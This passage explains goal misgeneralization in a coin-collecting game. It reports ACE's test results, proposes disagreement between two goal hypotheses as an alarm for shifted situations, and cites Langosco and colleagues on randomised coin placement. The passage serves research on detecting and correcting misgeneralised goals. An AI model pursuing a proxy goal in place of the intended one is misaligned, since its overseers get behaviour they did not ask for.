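| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

In tests on 50,000 new levels, ACE clearly helped, but even the better version missed the coin in 28 percent of them. Armstrong and colleagues did not use the disagreement as an alarm while the agent played. It would probably make a good one, because the two hypotheses disagree when the coin has been moved, and the agent in the help-seeking study rarely asked for help in that situation.

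The method works only if the unlabelled data contain the relevant change. If the coin had stayed at the far right in all 50 new levels, the images would not have distinguished the two goals. The members could also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as the background, and raise false alarms.

When designers can score some of the new situations, ordinary training may be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. ACE's approach is therefore most useful when designers can record new situations but cannot score them.
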